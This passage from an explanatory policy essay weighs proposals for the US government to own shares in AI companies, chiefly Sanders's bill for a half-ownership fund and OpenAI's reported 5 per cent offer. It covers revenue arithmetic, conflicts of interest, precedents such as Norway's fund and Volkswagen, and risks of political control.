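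The fund would have to earn about 2.2 trillion dollars a year on top of today's taxes to provide 30 per cent of government revenue, roughly the share Norway gets from oil. With a payout of 5 per cent, the AI companies would need to be worth nearly 90 trillion dollars, more than six times the present estimate. If job losses halved the government's other revenue, the companies would need to be worth only 45 trillion dollars.

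Even if the bill passed, federal officials would therefore depend on ordinary taxpayers for a long time. But they would gain power over AI developers as soon as the companies issued the shares, because the commission would then have half the votes.

### Objections and replies

A government that owns AI shares loses money when it regulates AI strictly. Abdullahi (2026) notes this conflict of interest in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety rule lowered the industry's value by 10 per cent, the fund in Sanders's bill would lose 700 billion dollars. Voters who received dividends might oppose the rule too.

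A defender could reply that corporate tax already gives the government an interest in AI profits. The federal government takes 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable profit. A 5 per cent shareholding would entitle it to about 4 cents of the remaining 79, for a total of about 25 cents. A 50 per cent shareholding would raise the total to about 60 cents. The objection is therefore much stronger against Sanders's bill than against Altman's offer. A stake in only one company would create a different problem, because officials would profit from favouring it over its competitors.

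Spreading the investments more widely helps but does not remove the problem. A fund that also owned companies that buy AI would gain when AI became cheaper. But in November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules under which its fund excludes companies, after the government warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology firms. The fund owned only a small percentage of each firm but had much to lose by selling.

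Companies might also offer shares in return for protection. Fortune wrote in June that giving away a small stake before going public would cost an AI company relatively little and win political goodwill. The report of OpenAI's 5 per cent offer appeared days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware. The timing alone is weak evidence of a bargain, because Altman was already pitching the idea before June.

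A government can help a company it partly owns without voting its shares, as the Intel case shows. After the government took its stake in Intel, Lutnick telephoned other technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Tim Cook, according to a New York Times account cited by a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The speaker thought that OpenAI would benefit from having the government as its "chief salesperson". American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, fears that suppliers would compete for connections in the White House and that AI companies would use their government directors to keep out new rivals.

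Sanders's bill guards against some of this. The tax would be compulsory, so companies could not bargain over it, and the fund could not rescue a failing AI company. Commissioners could not own AI shares, or work for an AI company for five years after leaving. These rules would not stop other officials from steering contracts towards companies half owned by the public.

Some critics see no need for shares and would tax the companies instead. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston, who wrote: "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax raises money without putting officials on company boards. Trammell and Ho would reply that a shareholder still receives dividends after a company moves out of the tax authorities' reach, provided the new host country respects the shareholder's ownership.

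Sanders favours public stakes mainly because they would allow political direction of AI companies, and he says that Americans must be able to slow AI down. Critics object to that political direction. American Action Forum expects the fund's directors to serve a political agenda at the expense of customers and innovation. It also doubts that the bill's ban on coordinating competitors would work, since the directors at every company would have the same goals. Wilkins and Tucker reply that the important question is whether the public gets any say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They note that many European and Asian governments own parts of large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault, and they criticise the Trump administration for making its deals with little or no public debate.

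The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes in Volkswagen, but this is a limited precedent because the state owns part of one carmaker rather than half of every carmaker. Norway chose the opposite design to Sanders's. It holds small stakes in foreign companies, which give its officials little influence over any of them.

To keep the president from directing the commission, the bill would let him dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several other commissions that had similar protection, and the Supreme Court let some of the dismissals take effect while the lawsuits continued. If the courts allowed the same with this commission, a president could replace its members and control half the votes in every large American AI company.
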